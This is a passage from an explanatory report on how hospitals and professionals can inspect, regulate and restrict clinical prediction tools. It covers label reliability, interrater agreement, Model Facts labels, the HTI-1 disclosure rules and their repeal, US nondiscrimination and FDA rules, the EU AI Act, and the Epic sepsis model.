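The same study gives the best evidence on the sixth question. Ötles and colleagues ran a silent trial of the model on 26,864 hospital stays and later extracted the same stays from the research archive. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77 percent differed between the live and archived versions at least once, but only 20 percent differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. Accuracy was 0.767 live and 0.783 from the archive, but the gap was not statistically significant. One cause of the differences was that doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so the team switched to records of the drugs nurses actually gave.

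The ACG model may have a similar problem with prescription data. Insurance claims show the prescriptions that patients filled, but many hospitals feed the model electronic records, which show the prescriptions that doctors wrote. Wang and colleagues note that Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average, so the mismatch could affect them more. A pharmacist could quickly explain how the two records differ, but it takes an analyst with access to both to find out whether the difference changes anyone's score.

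### When the labels are experts' opinions

Many diagnostic tools learn from labels that are much less certain than whether a patient was readmitted, because developers create the labels by asking doctors to look at an image and record an opinion. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers evaluate five tools of this kind. The managers were radiologists who also ran sections or AI projects. The researchers followed 23 of them, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

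All five tools came with impressive accuracy figures. A tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had a reported accuracy of 0.989. A mammogram tool had 0.93, 0.11 higher than radiologists. The managers took these numbers seriously because radiologists learn to judge any new equipment by the same measure. They also asked who had labeled the images and were reassured to learn that experienced specialists had done it.

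Then they ran pilots on the hospital's own images, comparing each tool mainly with the opinions of one or two of their own radiologists. None of the five met expectations. The tool for outlining brain tumors included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumor. Looking for reasons, the managers first found that the tools had less information than a radiologist does. The breast ultrasound tool, for example, used two cropped images and no clinical history. The test conditions were also artificial. In the mammogram study, the radiologists compared with the tool had not seen the patients' earlier images. The researchers withheld these images to make the comparison fair, but a radiologist who ignored them in practice would be committing malpractice.

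Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what," the answer an expert records, from "know-how," the work that makes the answer reliable, such as comparing old images, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. The labels contained only the answers, so high accuracy against them showed that a tool could reproduce a recorded opinion, not that it could do as well as a radiologist working normally.

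The managers eventually asked the same question about their own hospital's labels. One of them pulled up the label for a brain tumor, and the group could not agree that it was right. This also makes the pilots hard to interpret, because when a tool and a single radiologist disagree, either could be wrong. The study covers one department in 2019 and doesn't report the pilots' accuracy figures, so it is better evidence of how evaluations go wrong than of how good the tools were.

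The managers still continued with three of the five tools. They thought their existing method of measuring brain tumors was so poor that a flawed tool might improve on it, and they felt much the same about bone age. They accepted some errors from a chest X-ray tool because it would only move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would read every image. They were less sure about the two breast cancer tools, whose benefits were unclear and whose mistakes could be serious.

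*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, recommends asking the vendor how it made its labels and treats reluctance to discuss this as a serious warning sign. It then recommends checking the answer by searching technical reports for "ground truth" or "label." The US Food and Drug Administration publishes this information for regulated medical tools. The final step is to compare the labels with the profession's own best standard, which for breast cancer would be biopsy results and long-term follow-up. Even careful readers can find the source of a tool's labels confusing. The 2021 paper lists biopsies as the source of the mammogram tool's labels, while the 2023 article describes a breast cancer tool from the same fieldwork whose developers had a panel of radiologists judge single mammograms.

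### Measuring how far the labelers agree

The readmission score would run into the same difficulty if the hospital asked for one that predicts avoidable readmissions, because somebody would have to decide which ones were avoidable. Before trusting such a label, the hospital could have two doctors judge the same 100 cases separately. Suppose these are the results:

| | Second doctor: avoidable | Second doctor: not avoidable |
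|---|---|---|
| First doctor: avoidable | 10 | 10 |
| First doctor: not avoidable | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100, which sounds good. But each doctor called only 20 percent of the cases avoidable, and two people guessing at those rates would often agree by luck. Both would say "avoidable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases and "not avoidable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent, so chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the doctors achieved:

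kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *ACSC Indicator*, a study of avoidable hospital stays, uses the customary bands, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher nearly perfect. Our two doctors' kappa is only fair. If each had called half the cases avoidable and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.60. A practitioner should therefore ask how common each label is as well as how often the labelers agreed.

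Real reviewers do about as well as these invented ones. In the Hong Kong study, kappa for avoidability was 0.5, and pairs of reviewers had to discuss 178 of 603 cases to settle on an answer. Havranek and colleagues report simple percentages from 30 cases that two people reviewed. The reviewers agreed 96.7 percent of the time on whether a readmission was planned, and 82.1 percent on whether a potentially preventable one was most likely preventable. The second figure is lower than guessing would produce. Only 6.5 percent of potentially preventable readmissions in the full study ended up in the "most likely" group, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 88 percent of the time.

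Boussat, Cazzorla and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*, had four doctors review each of 108 unplanned readmissions. All four agreed in 51 cases, but they judged the readmission avoidable in only one of those. The researchers used a statistical model to infer the most probable answer for each case from the doctors' votes, and it classed 15 as avoidable. Measured against those inferred answers, one doctor found 20 percent of the avoidable cases and three others found 99 percent. These estimates are rough because each doctor saw only 40 to 56 cases, but a tool trained on one doctor's opinions would have depended heavily on which doctor it was.

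De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that hospital records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, so agreement between experts can't be measured directly. They propose estimating it by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and checking whether its confident predictions are based on decisions by many experts or only a few. They also warn that experts can be consistent because they share a mistaken belief. Even when a high kappa shows that a label is repeatable, someone who knows the field still has to judge whether it is right.

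### What a one-page label can tell a reader

Few doctors will have time to go through all this for each tool they use. A team at Duke University designed the Model Facts label to put the essentials on one page, like the information sheet that comes with a drug. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a model that predicted at admission which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss goals of care with them early. Somebody asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, a low predicted risk might only mean that intensive care had kept similar patients alive. An earlier fact sheet for the mortality model, included in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, warns against using it to set priorities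 for intensive care or to limit treatment.

The label has sections for the tool's name, location and version, a summary, how the tool calculates its score, how well it performed in tests, uses and directions, warnings, and links to further information. Sendak and colleagues completed one for a tool that predicts sepsis. A doctor reading it would learn not to use the tool after a patient's first episode of sepsis, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. The performance section is supposed to include results from the reader's own hospital, so each hospital that adopts the tool needs its own label.

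For the readmission score, a completed label would answer much of what a practitioner needs to ask about patients and purpose. It could state that the score predicts unplanned returns and warn staff not to treat it as a measure of who needs care. The format has no dedicated section for who assigned the training labels or how closely they agreed, when the record system stored each input, or how live data differ from the training data. Those omissions are understandable on one page, but they leave out several of the faults that are hardest to see from the bedside. Sendak and colleagues say that the label isn't comprehensive and needs rigorous testing. They also doubt that the usual accuracy score is useful to a doctor when an alert appears.

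A newer version of the label, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, adds fields to cover the 31 source attributes that a US health software rule required developers to disclose. Developers can still leave fields uninformative. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), guidance from the federal office that certifies health software, told clinicians that some entries might read "unknown" and that they should treat this as a sign of the tool's quality. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information inside software they already used, and they complained about developers' jargon. Terms that doctors learn in training, such as "false positives," worked better.

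### Tools built on large language models

If the hospital instead considers a tool that uses a large language model to read discharge notes and identify patients likely to return, much of this inspection is impossible. Developers of the leading models generally don't publish their training text, and nobody could read it all if they did. The text is not a set of past patients with recorded outcomes, so the hospital has no cohort to compare with its own and no readmission label to question. The ONC guidance put language models in the same category as readmission scores, but a form designed for a training cohort suits them poorly.

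One way around this is to keep the two kinds of software separate. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, from 2025, describes a system in which a conventional model calculates a patient's risk score for heart disease and a language model answers the doctor's questions about the score. The doctor can ask which variables the score uses, how its developers built it and which patients they trained it on. The doctor can still ask all six questions about the score, and can check the language model's answers against the score's documentation. This check is worthwhile because language models sometimes give fluent but wrong answers.

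When the language model makes the prediction itself, practitioners can still inspect its input for each patient. Many tools search a collection of documents, such as guidelines or the patient's record, and pass the relevant passages to the model along with the question. A doctor can open these sources and check that they are current, belong to the right patient and support the answer. The doctor can also check for missing sources, because software that retrieves only notes from the hospital's own system will miss an emergency visit to another hospital, just as a conventional score might.

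Practitioners should check the prompt, the written instructions that the tool sends to the model, as carefully as they check a label. It may define a readmission differently from how the hospital does, or include an instruction to consider whether a patient has insurance. Since prompts are in ordinary language, a nurse or social worker can read one and object to it. A vendor can change a prompt overnight, so the hospital should ask for the current version and for notice of changes.

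The hospital can use test cases to learn some of what the training data would have revealed. It can run the tool on past discharges whose outcomes it knows, after removing anything that staff wrote once the patient had left, because leakage is as much of a risk in notes as in codes. It can then change one detail, such as the patient's insurance or neighborhood, and see whether the answer changes. Running each case several times helps separate a real effect from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers.

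Disagreement among experts is also a problem when they have to grade the answers. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that where experts disagree about the correct answers, an expert may score no better than someone labeling at random. A language model's score on such cases would therefore be weak evidence of its ability, whether the score was poor or matched the doctors'. To address this, a hospital can have several clinicians grade each test case, then report the results separately for the cases on which they agreed.

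## What does the law let professionals see, and what does it make them check?

A hospital that wants to question a readmission score needs facts that only the developer has. Since January 2025, US federal rules have required many developers to disclose some of these facts, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Hospitals will still have a separate duty to look for discrimination in the tools they use, although a change in July 2026 probably weakened that duty as it applies to race.

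### The 31 source attributes

The disclosure requirement comes from the HTI-1 rule, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology published in January 2024. This agency, part of the US health department, certifies the software hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records. Developers don't have to seek certification, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software.

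HTI-1 covers predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of its certified software, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score. From January 2025, the developer had to give users a plain-language description of each tool's 31 source attributes, which fall into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What a hospital could learn about a readmission score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built it, who paid for it and what the number means |
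| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff it is for, and whether it should inform a decision or replace one |
| Cautions | 2 | Where not to use it, and its known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the developer left out, and whether race, sex or age is an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| Outside testing | 4 | Who tested it on other institutions' data, and how |
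| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness results, and any studies of its effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often anyone rechecks it, and how it performs on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises it and corrects faults |

The attributes give much the same information about patients and purpose as Duke's one-page Model Facts label and have similar gaps. A careful developer would name the predicted outcome when describing a tool's output, but no attribute covers who assigned the training labels, how much the labelers agreed, or when the record system stored each input.

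Coverage was also incomplete. If a hospital bought a tool from another company and ran it inside its record software, the software only had to provide a place to enter the attributes. The hospital had to get the information from the other company.

The second part of HTI-1 required developers to analyze the risks of their predictive tools, including unreliable or unfair results, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish a summary of how they did it. This part is easy to overlook because it gave doctors less to read. Hospitals could read the summary, but the main purpose was to make developers analyze and reduce the risks.

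### Why the agency is removing them

In December 2025 the agency proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove both parts. It published the final version on October 28, 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the federal audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, though a few unrelated provisions take effect on January 1. Developers therefore still have to provide the attributes for a few more weeks.

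The agency had wanted to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but settled for dropping 14 and revising seven, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still went ahead with removing the attributes requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the deleted paragraphs, which include the requirement to display the attributes, the risk-management duty and the related duty to keep both up to date.

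The proposal kept a reduced requirement for decision support. Certified software still had to let a hospital switch on predictive tools that use common kinds of patient data. It also had to let clinicians send feedback on alerts that follow written clinical rules, so that the hospital could export and study it. This gives clinicians a limited way to contest those alerts, but the feedback requirement has never covered predictive tools, which are harder to question.

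ASTP/ONC (2025), the agency's proposal under its name at the time, argues mainly that nobody was reading the attributes. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them during care. The agency knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them, or that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor tool or test one on local data. In 2024 it had predicted that better sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it could find no sign of those savings.

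The agency also objected that developers of certified software had to meet requirements that did not apply to other technology companies selling similar tools. It had no power to regulate those companies. The agency thought the requirements slowed innovation, and a January 2025 executive order required agencies to revise rules that hindered American leadership in AI.

The evidence for the first argument is weak. The attributes had been available for less than a year when the agency made its proposal. The agency's source for clinicians' lack of interest was a letter from the trade association of record software companies. The letter was dated April 2025, when the requirement was less than four months old and those companies were paying to comply with it. Nobody had to record who read the attributes, so public evidence of use was likely to be lacking even if people were reading them. But supporters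 of the rule could not point to measured benefits either, although the agency had predicted large ones to justify it.

The cost of the attributes alone is also hard to judge because the agency's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5. That figure is the present value of about $108 million a year, continuing indefinitely.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the final rule kept the arguments about clinicians and cost, and added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters replied that the people who needed the attributes worked in hospital governance, procurement and safety, and that bedside clinicians had never been the main readers. They said these staff used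 the attributes before a tool went live or when comparing its results with the vendor's promises.

Some evidence supports this. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centers, requires the attributes when a hospital adopts a clinical AI tool, and describes several major governance programs adopting the format. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) reports on an inquiry it opened in 2022 into hospitals' use of decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how vendors had built the models, because the vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias.

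The inquiry began before the attributes existed, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that they used it once they had it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, though people who join such a group are likely to care about the subject. Still, the commenters seem right about who the readers were. A committee choosing a tool for thousands of patients can spend an afternoon on its documentation, and one careful reader on the committee may be enough. The agency's argument about busy clinicians has little bearing on those committees.

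### The duty to look for discrimination

The rule on what hospitals must check is separate from HTI-1, which set disclosure requirements for developers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), the current rule under that section, covers "patient care decision support tools" in 45 CFR 92.210. The rule also counts Medicare Part B payments as federal money, so it applies to many doctors' private practices.

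The provision has three parts:

- A hospital or practice must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The prohibition took effect in July 2024, and the duties to identify and mitigate began in May 2025. These requirements apply to tools that support clinical decisions, whether computerized or not, such as neural networks and printed flowcharts, but not to billing systems that play no part in those decisions.

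A hospital clearly has to identify the kidney equation with the race multiplier. It would also have to identify the newer equation without race, because that equation uses age and sex. A tool on this list is not necessarily unlawful, since there are often good medical reasons to use age and sex. The hospital has to consider whether using them creates a risk of discrimination and what it can reasonably do about that risk. It might replace the tool, restrict it or train staff to treat certain results with caution.

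The care-management score, the best-known example of racial bias in a medical tool, is a much harder case. Race was not among its inputs, so a hospital would not have had to list it on that ground. If the score used age or sex, the hospital would have had to identify it for that reason, but might not have checked it for racial bias. Otherwise only the general prohibition would have applied. The duty to search is therefore best suited to tools that use a protected trait openly.

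How much effort is reasonable depends on the institution. In 2024 the department said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A small rural clinic does not have to make as much effort as a university hospital with its own data scientists.

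The source attributes would have made the first step easy for many tools by showing the hospital whether race, sex or age was an input. The California Department of Justice argues that removing them makes compliance much harder. The hospital remains responsible for the check, but must now persuade the developer to list the inputs. The removal might also give hospitals an excuse. If a developer refused to answer and no public source had the information, a hospital could plausibly say it had made a reasonable effort and failed.

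### The repeal of the race rules on disparate impact

Section 1557 takes its prohibition on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to any program that receives federal money. For decades, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had Title VI regulations that prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices with a discriminatory effect. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was removing the provisions on discriminatory effects, effective immediately.

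LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, describes the provisions the department removed. The most important one barred hospitals and other recipients from using criteria or methods of administration that had the effect of discriminating by race, color or national origin. A decision tool could easily be such a criterion. The department also removed a requirement that recipients overcome the effects of their past discrimination, and a provision that let them give special consideration to race to reach groups they underserved.

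The department's legal reason was that its own regulations had gone further than Title VI, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination. As a practical reason, it said that liability for effects pushed recipients toward racial balancing, meaning decisions based on race to make the numbers look acceptable. Paula Stannard, who directs its civil rights office, said it would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

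The repeal follows Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The department said it would have begun the changes even without the order. Unlike with HTI-5, it issued the rule without first asking for public comments.

Critics of the repeal worry about who can still bring a complaint. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Now that the department has given up that power, LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims against recipients of federal funds effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

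The intent test is also poorly suited to software. Nobody seems to have meant the care-management score to pass over sick Black patients. Under the old effects test, investigators could have asked the hospital to justify using the score, then considered whether a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues found such an alternative by changing the outcome the score was trained to predict. Under an intent test, the inquiry may end once the hospital shows that it chose the tool to control costs and improve care.

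The department's worry about racial balancing does have some basis, since a hospital under pressure to equalize its figures could set a lower threshold for one race, which would be disparate treatment. But a rule aimed at effects can also encourage repairs that involve no racial sorting, such as changing the label from cost to illness.

Statistics by race still matter in law. The department says it will consider disparities, along with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. If a hospital learned that its score underestimated Black patients' illness and kept using it without giving a reason, even though a better version was available, investigators could reasonably ask why. But knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. The Supreme Court has long required proof that the decision maker acted because of the effect, not merely in spite of it.

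### What remains of 45 CFR 92.210

The provision on decision tools, 92.210, is still in force. LeadingAge notes that the July changes are limited to Title VI, and the department did not amend 92.210. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court had already set aside the 2024 rule to the extent that it treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. In June 2026 the department told hospitals that the rule's core protections remained in effect. When the certifying agency finished HTI-5 in October, it relied on the nondiscrimination rule as one of the safeguards that made its own requirement unnecessary, which would make little sense if 92.210 had lapsed.

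The 2024 rule's reach on race is less certain. It takes its detailed prohibitions on racial discrimination from the Title VI regulations, so removing the effects test from those regulations probably removes it from the rule too. A lawyer could argue that 92.210 has its own wording, including a duty to reduce the "risk of discrimination," and that a duty to manage risk makes little sense if it only covers deliberate acts. That argument seems reasonable, but the present department seems unlikely to adopt it.

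In practice, the provision still clearly covers a tool that uses race as an input, because the hospital has to identify it and because treating patients differently by race can be intentional discrimination. A tool that leaves race out but works worse for Black patients is now largely beyond federal enforcement, unless other evidence points to intent. A tool that works worse for older or disabled patients is easier to challenge legally than one that works worse for Black patients, because the department's separate regulations on age and disability still cover some discriminatory effects.

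A cautious hospital would keep an inventory of its tools and their inputs, and record what it did about each risk. It may also decide to measure results by race for medical reasons, since a score that misses sick patients is a bad score regardless of how the law treats the cause.

### Tools that skip device review

The certifying agency pointed to the FDA as the other safeguard, but many decision tools never go through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

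- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

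The last condition is close to Pasquale's idea of inspection, since a developer can avoid device review partly by making its tool open to question. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language the tool's purpose, intended patients, required inputs, algorithm's logic, underlying data and test results. This information partly overlaps with the source attributes, so developers who want the exemption still have a reason to disclose it.

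The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it held that exempt software should give professionals a list of options instead of one specific answer. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when a list would have to include bad options just to satisfy a regulator. It also makes it more important that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, because a doctor shown one answer has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

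The exemption is unlikely to cover software for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review how the software reached its conclusion. An alarm for a life-threatening event would therefore usually count as a device, while a tool that suggests guideline-based treatment for high cholesterol could be exempt.

A practical weakness of the exemption is that developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and they don't have to show the FDA that clinicians read the explanation or can follow it. The health department's positions are also hard to reconcile. Its certifying agency dropped the source attributes partly because clinicians lack the time and training to use them, but the FDA's exemption assumes that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

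The certifying agency's reference to the FDA therefore offers little reassurance about an exempt tool. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside record software fall outside device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. That rule does not require a tool to be accurate. State laws that reserve certain decisions for clinicians don't fill the gap, because they don't specify what the developer has to reveal.

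### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts inspection, human oversight and monitoring in one law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and AI for certain listed uses, such as emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public health services. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the institution that uses the system the "deployer".

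| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Closest US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, the input data needed and, where appropriate, results for particular groups and facts about the training data | HTI-1's source attributes, until December 28, 2026 |
| 14 | Developer, with measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The FDA exemption's condition on independent review |
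| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, assigning trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitoring it and keeping its logs for at least six months | 45 CFR 92.210, for discrimination only |

Article 13 is less detailed than the 31 attributes but harder to avoid. A developer cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU without the instructions, whereas American certification is voluntary and HTI-1 covered only tools supplied with certified software. Breaking these duties can lead to fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

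Unlike the American rules, Article 14 addresses automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of this bias, but it does not specify how a developer should make that possible. A warning on the screen might satisfy a regulator without changing anyone's behavior.

Article 26 would change more of a hospital's daily work. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so naming a junior doctor who is afraid to overrule the software would not be enough. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must tell the developer and the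 authorities and suspend use. American federal law has no general duty of this kind for decision tools.

European practitioners will have to wait for most of this. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The main reason was a delay in the technical standards that developers need in order to comply. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to medical device law that would stop the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. If lawmakers adopt that proposal, many hospital tools will instead be subject to whatever similar duties the EU later writes into device law.

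Lawyers get less from the Act than doctors do. Its high-risk list covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but a private firm's software for sorting documents would not normally be on it.

### What institutions can get by contract

Where no rule applies, a hospital or law firm can make disclosure a condition of buying. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require disclosure of the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update. This could work better than HTI-1 in some respects, because the buyer can include tools from companies that HTI-1 never covered and ask for information the list left out, such as the source of the labels and when each input becomes available.

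An easier first step for hospitals that already use certified software is to save the existing attributes for each tool they run, which they can do until December 28. The copy will go out of date, but it records what the developer said about the tool's purpose and performance, so the hospital can compare later results with it.

A useful agreement would also cover the period after purchase. The hospital could ask for:

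- a silent trial on its own patients before it has to commit to the purchase
- results for the patient groups it serves, including small ones if the numbers allow
- written notice before the developer changes a model, threshold or prompt
- access to logs of scores, alerts and overrides, in a form its own analysts can use
- the right to switch the tool off, without a penalty, if it fails an agreed test.

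The logs matter because they help people notice when a tool goes wrong. Nonalgorithmic illustrates this with a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them, which means they reversed more than half of the cases the AI did not approve. The companies earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, which is one reason to want an independent record. These figures don't show which decisions were medically right, but Medicare could not have seen the pattern without records of both the AI's decision and the final one. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies.

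Bargaining power will limit what many buyers can get. A large hospital system may be able to insist on a silent trial, while a rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Hospitals could reduce the difference by all asking for the same document, such as the Coalition for Health AI's model card, because a vendor that has filled it in for one customer can easily give it to the next. According to the California letter, 36 health systems were using the card in 2025. If Article 13 takes effect as planned, American buyers could also ask for the instructions vendors must write for European customers.

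Some information will be unavailable however well the buyer negotiates. A company that builds a tool on another firm's language model may not know what text the model was trained on, so it cannot promise to disclose that. A contract can still require the company to name the model, provide the prompt and pay for tests on the buyer's own cases. Law firms depend on such contracts for information about most of their tools, because no federal rule has given them anything like the source attributes.

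## How can professionals restrict where and how a tool is used?

A purchase contract can give a hospital the right to information about a tool and the right to switch it off. Limiting where the tool is used often makes more sense than switching it off entirely, because the same software can work well in one department or hospital and badly in another. Hospitals, professional bodies and legislatures can all restrict a tool to the places where it helps.

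### Why a tool that works in one place fails in another

The simplest reason is prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. A tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 80 percent of patients with the condition and 10 percent of those without it. If a specialist clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition, it flags 160 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800. So 160 of the 240 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 67 percent.

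A general practice then runs the same tool on 1,000 patients, of whom only one in fifty has the condition. It flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 others, so 16 of 114 flags, or 14 percent, are right. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A doctor who moved from the clinic to the practice and kept trusting every flag would be wrong about six times in seven. The practice might still use the tool for reassurance, since only 4 of the 886 patients it didn't flag there were sick, compared with 40 of 760 at the clinic.

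This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, but they often vary. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis tool at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its accuracy score was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An earlier version showed a similar pattern across nine other hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick person's other problems.

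High prevalence makes a tool's flags more reliable, but it also tends to come with harder cases, which make them less reliable. A hospital can't work out the net effect from the developer's figures.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent.

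Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis in training the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had set its onset as the time a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which made it poorly suited to finding cases they overlooked.

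It also used antibiotics as an input, which clearly risked leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of information helped, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The model scored 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed predictions made after staff had begun tests or treatment, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Earlier predictions were also based on less information, which may explain part of the drop.

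Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the threshold was low and suited "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net," and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

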